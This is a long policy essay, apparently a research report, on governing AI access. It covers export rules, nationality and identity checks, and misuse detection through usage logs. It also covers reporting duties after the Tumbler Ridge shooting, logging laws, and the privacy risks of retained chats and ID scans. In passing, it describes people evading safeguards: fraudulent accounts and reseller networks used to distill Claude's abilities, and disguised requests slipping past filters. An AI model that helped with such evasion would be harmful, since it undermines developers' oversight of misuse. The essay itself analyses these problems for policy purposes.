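Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that using a model probably doesn't count as a release, because the user sees an answer but never the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology was not in itself a release, and it had long treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The Remote Access Security Act would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had the power to control remote access.

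The government could reply that people can copy a model's abilities by distilling its answers into another model. The law review compares this to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct something like a finished program's source code, yet the deemed-export rule excludes finished programs. The law review argues that a slow and imperfect way of copying a model likewise shouldn't make every conversation with it an export.

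Rozenshtein finds the government's position more plausible. The weights are clearly technology, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect only its foreign employees. The models' answers may be a better target, because export law covers information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which might include instructions for a cyberattack. But the letter restricted access to the models as a whole, including for Canadians who wanted help with legal documents. To justify that, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably stop the dangerous answers.

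The risk of military use by China or Russia is also a weak reason to bar people from every other country. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, so the court may never decide the question. BIS's November chip rule again required a licence for the hardware and not for its remote use, which fits the older view of the law better than the June letter does.

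### What a nationality check would require

Even with more time, Anthropic would have struggled to separate its users by nationality. The order exempted lawful permanent residents as well as citizens. A foreign passport doesn't show whether its holder is a permanent resident, and an American driving licence usually doesn't show whether its holder is a citizen, so Anthropic's new ID checks would not have been enough without further documents. HSF Kramer notes that the company has since changed its privacy policy so that it can collect data on citizenship and nationality.

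The bigger difficulty is that many people use a model through another company's product. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a nationality rule could apply to API connections, internal tools and automated agents as well as to people who log in directly. In the earlier example, the developer knows the bookkeeping company but not the accountant. To obey a similar order, the bookkeeping company would have to check the nationality of every accountant who used its program and block model requests from anyone the order excluded.

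The Commerce Department's 2024 cloud rule would have been easier to follow, because it treated anyone located in the United States as American. A provider could have used addresses and payment details to make a reasonable judgement about a customer's location. But the rule would also have counted a foreign agent in Chicago as American.

A government that wants to restrict users by nationality therefore needs to give companies time to build a system for checking it. It also needs to decide which documents companies should accept and who is responsible for people using a model through someone else's product. Without these decisions, a company ordered to restrict users by nationality can comply only by shutting everyone out. An order to bar named organisations would be more practical, since a developer can at least search its accounts for them.

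### Fake accounts and intermediaries

Identity rules also have to deal with people who lie. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and copy its abilities. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so its own rules already barred all three.

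The companies copying Anthropic's models got in through intermediaries that resell access and hide who is asking. Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. The 24,000 accounts involved averaged only about 670 exchanges each, no more than a busy programmer might send in a few weeks. Anthropic has an interest in publicising the problem because it competes with these companies and supports strict export controls, but it is also admitting that thousands of false customers got past its checks.

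Stricter checks would make each false account more expensive. If a convincing false identity costs $100, a company that needs 24,000 of them would pay $2.4 million, or about 15 cents per exchange. The company might accept that price if it would otherwise spend far more on research. The checks would still help if model developers could close the false accounts quickly, since the company would have to keep buying new ones.

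A fraudster who needs only one account would pay $100 once, which would deter some opportunists but not the person in the earlier example who expected to make $20,000. Criminals can also take over an honest customer's account or pay someone to open one. An identity check shows at best who opened an account, so a developer has to watch for changes in how people use it.

Cloud providers can check identities more easily than model providers can, because a customer with a false identity has to maintain it through a long negotiation and pay tens of millions of dollars. But a company with that much money can also afford lawyers, shell companies and a respectable local partner. The smuggling cases show that people will do this much to get chips, and they would probably do the same to rent computing power.

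### The experience of banks

Banks have decades of experience with identity checks. US law requires them to identify their customers, including the people who own corporate customers, watch accounts and report suspicious activity. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that complying with rules against financial crime cost $274 billion worldwide in 2022, including $40.7 billion in the United States. The estimate is from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services. The company's next worldwide estimate was $206 billion, and a change that large in a year suggests neither figure is very precise.

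The results look poor beside these costs. In a 2020 article in *Policy Design and Practice*, Ronald Pol estimated that the rules against money laundering affect less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances, and that complying with them costs more than a hundred times the money recovered.

Both estimates depend on knowing how much money criminals make, which nobody can measure well. Michael Levi, Peter Reuter and Terence Halliday argued in 2018 that the system couldn't be properly evaluated without better data. European figures are somewhat higher than Pol's. Europol estimated that EU countries confiscated 1.1 percent of criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014, and in 2023 it put confiscations below 2 percent of organised crime's yearly proceeds.

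Recovered money is also an incomplete measure of success. It leaves out convictions that relied on bank records and crimes that people didn't attempt because they had no safe way to bank the proceeds. These benefits could be large, but Pol's critics can't easily measure them either. AI developers would have the same difficulty, since they can count the accounts they refuse but not the attacks they prevent.

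Banking offers some clearer lessons about enforcement. Between 1972 and 1985, US regulators barely enforced the rule that banks report cash payments over $10,000, and few banks followed it. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985. Customers also learned to split cash payments to stay below the limit, much as an AI developer might divide its training between cloud providers. Congress made splitting payments to avoid reporting a crime, but banks still have to notice the pattern.

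Banks also have far more international support than AI companies do. Most countries follow common standards against money laundering, and 166 national financial intelligence units exchange information through one organisation. No similar network exists for cloud computing, so a customer that fails a check in one country can try another.

The cost of identity checks depends heavily on where companies carry them out. A cloud provider could spend $100,000 investigating the customer behind the $65 million order and add less than 0.2 percent to the price. At $5 per person, checking a model's 300 million users would cost $1.5 billion. If the checks wrongly rejected 1 percent of them, 3 million people would lose access or have to appeal. Checking everyone would be hard to justify for an ordinary chatbot, but a developer could check only the few users who want help with work such as finding software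 flaws.

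## Usage logs and the detection of misuse

A fraudster who passes an identity check can then send requests for months. To detect the misuse, a developer has to look at the requests themselves. The largest developers already do this under their own rules, while many of the relevant laws are new or not yet in force.

### From a request to a ban

Each request to a model can leave a record of the account, the time, the network address, the number of tokens, the user's text and files, and the model's answer. If the request comes through another company's product, the model's developer may have the text without knowing who wrote it.

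Companies largely decide for themselves how long to keep these records. OpenAI's default has been to store requests sent through its API for up to 30 days to check for abuse, though some approved customers can have it store nothing. Anthropic's 2025 policy let it keep a conversation for up to two years if its filters had flagged it, and the filters' scores for up to seven. Quick deletion protects users but hides misuse that develops slowly. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that a message can look harmless alone but worrying as part of a pattern across several conversations.

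Staff cannot read the conversations of hundreds of millions of people, so software screens them first. OpenAI uses classifiers, reasoning models, lists of blocked terms and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. Anthropic uses hash-matching to find known images of child sexual abuse among users' uploads, and reports them to NCMEC, the US clearing house for such reports.

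Developers can filter for misuse before or after the user receives an answer, and Anthropic does both. A filter that runs before can block the answer but has to be fast. One that runs afterwards is too late to block it, but can compare many conversations with the help of software that summarises them in bulk. People can also disguise their requests to get past a filter, and developers often learn of a new disguise only after someone has used it.

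When OpenAI's software flags an account, a trained reviewer looks at the conversation and the user's past behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the case, ban the user or ask for a deeper investigation. A ban can cover the user's other accounts, and the user can appeal. OpenAI tells the police only when it sees an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others, so it does not report most cases to them.

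### A hundred false alarms for each misuser

Reviewers are necessary because serious misuse is rare. Suppose that one user in 100,000 is a misuser, and that a filter flags 99 percent of misusers and 0.1 percent of everyone else. Among 100,000 users, it would flag

1 × 0.99 ≈ 1 misuser and 99,999 × 0.001 ≈ 100 innocent users.

If p is the share of users who are misusers, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the chance that a flagged user is a misuser is

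pd ÷ (pd + (1 − p)f).

Here, about 1 percent of flagged users are misusers. Detecting every misuser would barely change that share, but cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01 percent would leave only 10 innocent users flagged for each misuser.

Suppose a reviewer examines everyone the filter flags, confirms 95 percent of the misusers, and clears 98 percent of the innocent users. That leaves about 0.94 misusers and two innocent users, so nearly one in three remaining suspects is a misuser.

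If each review takes 15 minutes and costs $10, the 101 reviews cost $1,010, or about one cent per user, far less than the $10 of expected harm per user in the earlier misuse example. For a service with 300 million users, one round of screening would require about 303,000 reviews, which would take 76,000 hours and cost $3 million. The screening would identify about 2,800 misusers and miss 180.

The greater harm is to innocent people. Strangers would read the conversations of 300,000 of them, and 6,000 would still be under suspicion afterwards. That second number could be higher, because the filter and the reviewer may make the same mistakes. For example, both might flag a crime novelist's questions. If reviewers wrongly confirmed 20 percent of these innocent users, there would be 20 innocent people under suspicion for each misuser.

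It also matters whether the false-alarm rate applies to users or to conversations. If a filter wrongly flags 0.1 percent of conversations, someone who has 100 of them in a year has a chance of

1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5 percent

of at least one false alarm.

Appeals provide a rough check on bans. Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 banned accounts and 35,000 appeals in the first half of 2025. For the second half, No AI Lockout's *Public Data. Public Sources*, a campaign page that quotes the company's figures, gives 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 successful appeals. The success rate of about 3 percent is limited evidence that the bans were correct, because Anthropic judges the appeals itself and someone who has wrongly lost an account may switch to a competitor instead of appealing.

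How many false alarms are acceptable depends on the response to each alarm. A hundred false alarms cause little inconvenience if each person only loses one answer, but serious inconvenience if each person gets a visit from the police. Officers who keep finding nothing will also start to ignore the warnings.

### Tumbler Ridge and the duty to report

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two relatives at home and six people at a school before taking her own life, the broadcaster DW reports. OpenAI's software had flagged her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

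O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, described the company's decisions in a letter to Canada's AI minister. A person had reviewed the account and OpenAI had banned it. The company did not tell the police because it had seen no credible and imminent planning. It discovered the user's second account only after her name became public.

The filter had therefore detected the first account, and the failure was OpenAI's decision not to report it to the police. OpenAI has since relaxed its criteria, which no longer require a user to have mentioned a target, a method and a time. O'Leary wrote that the company would report the same account today. The new criteria will probably also send more innocent people's conversations to the police, and the letter gives no estimate of how many.

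Few laws require companies to report misuse to the authorities. US companies must report child sexual abuse material that they know about, but they don't have to search for it. Federal law allows but doesn't require them to volunteer a user's messages to the authorities in an emergency that threatens someone's life. When governments ask for data, OpenAI (2025) requires valid legal process or a good-faith belief that there is such an emergency. In the EU, hosting services must report suspected crimes that threaten life or safety, but it is unclear how far that duty covers chatbots.

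Canada's government introduced an online safety bill, Bill C-34, on 10 June 2026. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* explains that AI chatbot services would have to reduce the risk of harmful content and behaviour, take emergency measures in a crisis and publish safety plans. A new Digital Safety Commission would enforce these duties. DLA Piper (2026) puts the maximum administrative penalty at $10 million or 3 percent of global revenue, whichever is greater, with higher fines for the most serious offences.

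The bill would not require companies to tell the police about threats. According to McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34*, companies would have to describe any procedure they have for alerting the police to serious risks and disclose how often they use it. If the police shared the outcomes, these figures would show how many people a company reports for each case that turns out to be real.

Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal advocacy group, expects Bill C-34 to cause over-reporting. In *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an article in The Epoch Times, he points to a section that requires chatbots to interrupt a conversation immediately if the user expresses an intention to commit suicide, self-harm or serious violence. They must also refer the user to a suitable crisis service, which he thinks could include the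 police. Neilson argues that companies would have to monitor everything to comply, and that vague duties with large penalties would lead them to report doubtful cases.

Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* says the bill does not require companies to search proactively for harmful content. Both readings may be right. A chatbot has to process each message to answer it, so it could interrupt a conversation without anyone searching stored logs. But a company wanting to prove to the commission that its chatbot responded properly would have a reason to keep the conversation. Neilson's concern about the police is speculative as the bill stands, though the public reaction to Tumbler Ridge gives companies a reason to over-report with or without a law.

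Pressure for a stricter rule has continued. In September, British Columbia's attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat*, 2026). Days later, after media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the shooter, Prime Minister Mark Carney said that Parliament would address AI safety that autumn, but it wasn't clear whether he meant Bill C-34 or a new law (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026). By 5 December, a House of Commons committee had one day of testimony left and expected to consider amendments in the new year (MediaPolicy.ca, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026).

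### What companies must record

The EU's AI Act requires logging for purposes other than catching fraudsters. The rule applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess credit or help the police, which must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetimes. The companies that make and use these systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period.

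For remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, the Act requires logs to record at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who checked the result. Such records could benefit a rejected job applicant or a wrongly identified passer-by by helping investigators find out what the system did. The Act doesn't classify an ordinary chatbot as high-risk merely because somebody could misuse it.

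These duties haven't started. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of them were due to apply. It postponed the rules for uses such as hiring and credit until 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, until 2 August 2028.

China's rules are already in force and aim more directly at users. Since 2017, its Cybersecurity Law has required network operators to keep logs of network activity and security incidents for at least six months. Its synthetic media rules, in effect since January 2023, require services to verify users' real identities before letting them publish, and to check users' inputs and the system's outputs.

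Generative AI services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. If a provider finds someone using its service for illegal activity, it must warn, restrict or cut off the user, keep the records and report the case. Since September 2025, a provider that gives a user AI-generated content without a visible label has had to record who received it and keep that record for at least six months.

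Chinese law imposes a general duty to report, which Canada's bill does not. The duty covers far more than violence, since illegal activity in China can include political speech. The 2023 generative AI rules forbid companies from unlawfully keeping inputs that identify a user, but that offers little protection when another law requires companies to keep them.

A six-month retention period may be too short for some investigations. If OpenAI had kept the Tumbler Ridge account's records for only six months after banning it in June 2025, it would have deleted them before the shooting.

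### What developers have caught

OpenAI said in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. The networks' activities included scams, hacking, covert influence campaigns and attempts by authoritarian governments to control people. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes, among other cases, a Cambodian network that posed as a dating agency to defraud young men in Indonesia.

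Anthropic has published an analysis of 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 560 of them (67.3 percent) had used AI to write malware or other attack tools. By comparison, Anthropic banned more than 2 million accounts for all reasons in 2025.

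Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* lists seven kinds: hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance, conventional weapons, biological misuse, fraud and the copying of Claude's abilities. Only one case, a copying case, involved the company's most capable models. Stricter access rules may have kept misusers away from those models, or misusers may have found cheaper ones good enough.

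Some of these bans came after the misuse had already caused harm. In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used its coding assistant to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In September, it stopped a Chinese state-sponsored group that had targeted about 30 organisations and broken into a few.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two influence campaigns whose accounts the company had banned. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the Russian operators ran a false research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. They used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials. The centre's local employees, who apparently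 didn't know whom they were working for, wrote much of its published research, so banning ChatGPT accounts wouldn't stop that part of the work.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators' social media comments attracted little attention. Both groups hid their locations with virtual private networks. The earliest Iranian article that OpenAI found dates from July 2025, about 15 months before the company announced the bans.

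Operators often revealed themselves through the paperwork they did with ChatGPT. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a group running fake American and Chinese immigrant personas that asked ChatGPT to polish its work reports, which discussed how to avoid exposure. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes Cambodian scammers who used ChatGPT to keep records of workers' debts and fines, which suggested forced labour. A meter on a data centre could not have revealed the contents of these documents.

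### What the reports cannot count

None of these reports can show how much misuse the developers missed. A company that bans 1,000 fraudsters may have caught nearly all the fraudsters using its service, or only 1 percent. A rise in bans could come from more misuse, better detection or more customers. Companies also choose which successes to publish, and they can't report operations they never noticed.

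The Cambodian case suggests that usage logs alone may not reveal misuse or the harm it causes. OpenAI began investigating only after a tip from WhatsApp. The network may have contacted hundreds of people, and OpenAI doesn't know how much they lost. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* likewise lists outside partners and public sources among the ways its team finds misuse.

People who misuse AI also divide their work among several companies' models, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out. Each company's log might then look fairly innocent. OpenAI had earlier found a returning Russian operation using ChatGPT to write instructions for what appeared to be other companies' video generators.

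Companies could estimate what they miss by comparing two sources, as biologists do when they count fish in a lake. Suppose that a developer's filters find 200 fraudulent accounts and outside tips identify 50, of which 10 are also on the filters' list. The filters caught 10 of the 50, or 20 percent, so the total is probably about

200 ÷ 0.2 = 1,000 accounts.

This works only if the filters are as likely to catch the accounts in the tips as other misused accounts. An outside auditor could also plant test accounts and see how many the company catches, though this would test only for the kinds of misuse the auditor thought of.

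### Models without a provider's log

If a fraudster runs an open-weight model on private hardware, the developer has no log to search and no account to ban. The fraudster can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

Estimates from 2026 put open-weight models about 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability. Running a model with more computing power can narrow this gap. Goemans and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Monitoring closed models therefore delays many kinds of misuse by a year at most. The delay is still useful if defenders use it to fix software or warn likely victims.

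A common reply is that anyone who wants to use an open-weight model on a large scale will have to rent chips from a cloud provider. The provider normally can't read its customers' conversations, but it can see the number of chips and the hours they run. Ansari lists what else it can see: the type of chips, how they are connected, how much power they draw and how much data crosses the network.

Ansari cites classifiers that used these patterns to recognise AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. But nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against customers who try to disguise their work, and accuracy falls when training is spread across providers. Even a perfect classifier would show only that a customer was training or running a model, and both are usually legal.

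| Where the model runs | Who can keep a log | What the log can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the developer's service | The developer | Requests, answers and patterns of use | Work done with other models |
| On rented chips | The cloud provider | The paying customer, chip-hours, power and network traffic | What the model is asked to do |
| On private hardware | The owner | Whatever the owner chooses to record | Everything, if the owner records nothing |

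The amount of hardware needed for misuse depends on the harm. A server with eight chips that writes 5,000 tokens a second, about a third of what DeepSeek reported per server for its own service in 2025, would take about 28 hours to write a million fraudulent messages of 500 tokens each. At $3 per chip-hour, the rent would be about $670, and no cloud provider would find such an order unusual.

Ten thousand hacking agents, each generating 50 tokens a second, would need 100 of these servers, or 800 chips. The new US rule on remote access begins to apply slightly below that, at about 760 chips. The servers would cost $2,400 an hour and draw about 1.1 megawatts. A cloud provider would notice the order, but a popular translation service might place an identical one, so the provider would have to ask what the chips were for.

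The reply is therefore strongest for harms that need many agents at once, weak for mass fraud, and weaker still for requests for a few pages of dangerous advice. A criminal group could also buy the eight chips for about $240,000, and the seller's invoice might then be the only record outside the group.

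## What each strategy reveals about people and firms

AI regulations differ widely in how much information about people and firms they require someone to record. An invoice for chips shows who bought them, where they went and what they cost. A chatbot's log can show what a user was planning, and what they asked a month earlier about a rash or a divorce.

| Instrument | Data it needs | Who holds the data | For how long | Who else could obtain it |
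|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity levy | Power used at each site | Supplier, state agencies | Until the time for audits runs out | Journalists, where public records laws allow |
| Chip licence | Buyer, address, type and number of chips | Exporter, BIS | Five years for US exporters | Customs officers, prosecutors |
| Token tax | Sales or token volumes, customer's country | Developer, cloud provider, tax office | Usually at least three years in the US | Foreign tax offices, under treaties |
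| KYC rule | Names, addresses, identity documents | Provider, identity-checking firms | Two years after an account closes, under Commerce's 2024 proposal | Police with a subpoena, thieves |
| Content monitoring | Requests, answers, files | Developer or application | From no time at all to several years | Reviewers, police with a warrant, opponents in lawsuits |

A Virginia data centre files monthly state tax returns, which contain no information about the people its machines served. Records of what users ask an AI grow with every question, and the user often decides how long they last. OpenAI keeps a consumer's ChatGPT conversation until the user deletes it, then normally erases it within 30 days, so someone who never deletes anything may leave a record covering several years.

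### Business secrets in meters and chip records

Companies sometimes treat even a meter reading as secret. In 2021 The Oregonian newspaper asked the city of The Dalles, Oregon, how much water Google's data centres there used. The city sued to keep the figures private and gave up after more than a year. The records showed that Google used over a quarter of the city's water.

Frequent electricity readings reveal more than monthly totals. If a site's load rose by 25 megawatts one morning and fell 100 days later, a rival could guess that someone had trained a model on about 20,000 chips and estimate when it would be released.

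Home electricity readings are personal. In 2018, a US appeals court held that the city of Naperville, Illinois, was searching homes when its utility recorded their electricity use every 15 minutes, because the data showed what people were doing indoors. The court allowed the practice, partly because the city wasn't looking for crimes. A tax that covered open-weight models run on home computers would need similar data.

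The central registry of chips that Avellar and Grunewald propose would be more sensitive than any meter, because it would list the holdings of every large owner in one place. Developers could learn how much computing power their rivals had. National totals would show each country's capacity for military AI, and saboteurs could use the addresses to find the chips. US law generally keeps export licence applications confidential, but a registry that depended on resellers and foreign governments would be harder to protect.

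A token tax could expose customers as well as developers. A law firm whose token use triples for three weeks is probably working on something large, and anyone who sees the token counts could infer that without reading the work. Tax offices have demanded customer files from technology companies before. In 2016 the US tax agency sought records on about half a million customers of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, to find those who had not paid tax. A judge later cut the demand to around 14,000 accounts.

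The developer would owe a token tax, so the tax office would usually need only totals. But if businesses were exempt, auditors would also have to examine customers, who could falsely claim to be businesses.

Officials who disclose tax returns face criminal penalties, but leaks still happen. Charles Littlejohn, a contractor for the US tax agency, leaked the returns of Donald Trump and thousands of other wealthy Americans, and was sentenced to five years in prison in 2024. A similar leak of token-tax returns could embarrass many companies, but it wouldn't contain anyone's conversations.

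### How a copyright case reached private chats

The largest known demand for chatbot conversations came from newspapers, which wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how it used their journalism. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training models on its articles, and other publishers joined later.

In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the free version of ChatGPT, most paid subscriptions and most use of the API. It did not affect ChatGPT's enterprise and education customers, or API customers whose contracts prevented OpenAI from storing their data. Ordinary users therefore could no longer have their chats permanently deleted, while large organisations kept their usual privacy.

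OpenAI and the newspapers later agreed to end the preservation duty (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order*, 2025). It stopped applying to new conversations on 26 September 2025. In October, OpenAI said it still held some data from April to September, but none from users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

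By then the dispute had moved from keeping conversations to handing them over. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* puts the first demand at 1.4 billion conversations. By July 2025 the plaintiffs were asking for 120 million, according to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million with identifying details removed, then proposed to do its own search of the sample and hand over only the relevant chats. Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million.

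The sample covered conversations from December 2022 to November 2024 and left out business customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. He agreed that chats unrelated to the newspapers' articles could matter, because OpenAI's fair use defence depended on how people used ChatGPT in general. He also found that users had weaker privacy interests than people whose phone calls were secretly recorded, since users had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI, as Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI must produce millions of user conversation logs in discovery* reports.

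Stein relied on three safeguards, which were the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order limiting who could see the data. The second is the least certain. Suppose that one conversation in ten contains something identifying, and that OpenAI's software successfully cleans 99 percent of those. The number still identifying someone would be

20,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 20,000.

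OpenAI (2025) cited the legal scholar Paul Ohm's work on the failure of anonymisation when it objected to the order. A well-known failure in 2006 also involved about 20 million records. The internet company AOL published users' searches with numbers in place of their names, and New York Times reporters soon identified one user from what she had searched for.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets of logs, one of 78 million and one of 10 million. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows AI copyright cases, quotes her instruction that the two sides agree on how to remove identifying details. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these logs predate a filter that OpenAI added to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text. On the same assumptions, the two sets would contain another 88,000 identifying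 conversations.

In July the newspapers asked the court to punish OpenAI for withholding datasets and logs (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). They also accused it of deleting conversations, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. A developer that deletes logs to protect its users may therefore later face accusations of destroying evidence.

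### Police requests and confidentiality

Police have asked for far fewer conversations. OpenAI received 13 government requests for the content of users' accounts in the second half of 2024. In the second half of 2025, it received 75 and disclosed content from 84 accounts. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 content requests for the first half of 2026, and 620 for other data such as names and network addresses. Anthropic received only two content requests in the second half of 2025. These numbers are small for services with hundreds of millions of users, but OpenAI's content requests grew elevenfold in 18 months.

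OpenAI requires a warrant before it gives US police the content of conversations, but a subpoena, which is easier to get, can be enough for other account data. Stanford CIS (2026), a research centre on internet law, argues that the Stored Communications Act of 1986 already requires a warrant for prompts and answers.

Constitutional protection for chatbot histories is less settled. The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches, but under the third-party doctrine they can lose that protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (May 2026) found no federal ruling on whether the doctrine covers chatbot histories.

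A month later the Supreme Court narrowed the doctrine in a bank robbery case in which police had used a warrant to make Google search for phones near the scene. *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) held that getting a suspect's location history from Google was a search, and compared the history to emails and documents that people regard as their own even when Google stores them. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court geofence ruling expands constitutional privacy protection for electronic records* notes that the remark about emails wasn't part of the binding decision. The ruling makes protection for chatbot conversations more likely, since they reveal more than most location records do.

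The court didn't decide whether a warrant can cover everyone who was near a crime. The same question arises when police know what someone typed but not who typed it. In September 2025 federal investigators were looking for a suspect in a child exploitation case who had told an undercover agent about his ChatGPT prompts. In one, he had asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from Star Trek. The investigators obtained a warrant requiring OpenAI to identify the user who had entered that prompt.

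That warrant probably exposed few innocent people because the prompt was so unusual. A warrant for everyone who had asked how long a poison stays in the blood would probably expose many more. Stanford CIS (2025) argues that such "reverse" warrants are inherently too broad. Colorado's highest court required a warrant for similar searches of search-engine records, but Pennsylvania's did not.

Conversations with a chatbot also lack the protection of conversations with a lawyer. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, consulted Claude about his defence after learning of a fraud investigation. FBI agents searching his home found about 31 documents recording the exchanges, according to HSF Kramer's *New York court finds that client chats with Claude are not privileged* (2026). Judge Jed Rakoff let prosecutors use them. According to O'Melveny's *S.D.N.Y. First-of-its-Kind Ruling* (2026), he reasoned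 that chats with the consumer version of Claude weren't confidential and that Heppner's lawyers hadn't asked him to use it.

A federal court in Michigan reached a different result for a plaintiff who had no lawyer. Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco* reports that the court refused to make the plaintiff hand over AI material prepared for the case, reasoning that AI programs are "tools, not persons". Baker Donelson's *Are your AI chats discoverable* reconciles the rulings based on whether the user was also acting as their own advocate. People who have a lawyer but consult a chatbot on their own may therefore have less protection than people with no lawyer.

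Heppner's case also shows the limits of controlling what companies store, because the evidence came from his home. Waldvogel and De Vynck (2026), in *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*, found 12 court cases in two years that cited chatbot logs. In one, a Missouri student let police search his phone, and they found he had asked ChatGPT about the consequences of smashing cars. A defence lawyers' group told the reporters that most people consent to such searches.

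### Passports and selfies

Identity checks create a different risk, because criminals can use a stolen passport scan regardless of what its owner asked the chatbot. Anthropic's ID checks can require a passport or driving licence, a selfie and a digital template of the user's face. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that the checks apply to a small group of flagged users who want to appeal, and that an outside company, Persona, carries them out.

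Other companies that collected such documents have lost control of them. In 2024 the news site 404 Media reported that AU10TIX, which checked identities for companies including TikTok and Uber, had left an employee's login details exposed for more than a year. Those details gave access to links to people's identity documents. AU10TIX said it had found no sign that anyone had misused the data.

In July 2025 hackers took about 72,000 images from Tea, an app on which women share warnings about men. About 13,000 were selfies or identity documents that users had submitted for verification. Tea said it had kept them to meet law enforcement requirements. That October the chat service Discord announced that a breach involving a customer-service contractor might have exposed identity photos from about 70,000 users. Many had sent the photos to appeal decisions about their age, and Anthropic asks flagged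 users for something similar.

The danger depends on how many documents a company keeps and for how long. If N people submit documents, the yearly chance of a breach is q, and the company keeps each document for T years, the expected number of people exposed is about

N × q × T.

Suppose a law made a chatbot company check the identity documents of 300 million users, and the company had a 1 percent chance each year of a breach that exposed everything in storage. Keeping scans of the documents for two years would expose 6 million people on average. Deleting each scan after a day would cut that to about 8,000, but the company couldn't then show the scan to a regulator who later asked whether the check was genuine.

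### Do people hold back?

People may also avoid useful questions if they think someone is watching. The best evidence predates chatbots. In June 2013, Edward Snowden revealed how much internet traffic the US government collected. Jonathon Penney found that visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects then fell by a fifth or more. Reading those articles was legal, and many of the readers were presumably students or people following the news.

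Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries over the same period. People searched less for terms they thought might get them into trouble with the US government. Outside the United States, they also searched less for personally sensitive terms.

Both studies compare behaviour before and after a single event, so other news could explain part of the change. Elizabeth Stoycheff's 2016 experiment avoided that problem by reminding only some participants that the government might be monitoring them. She then showed everyone a fictional Facebook post about American air strikes. The reminder made participants less willing to share their opinion if they thought surveillance was justified and believed most people disagreed with them.

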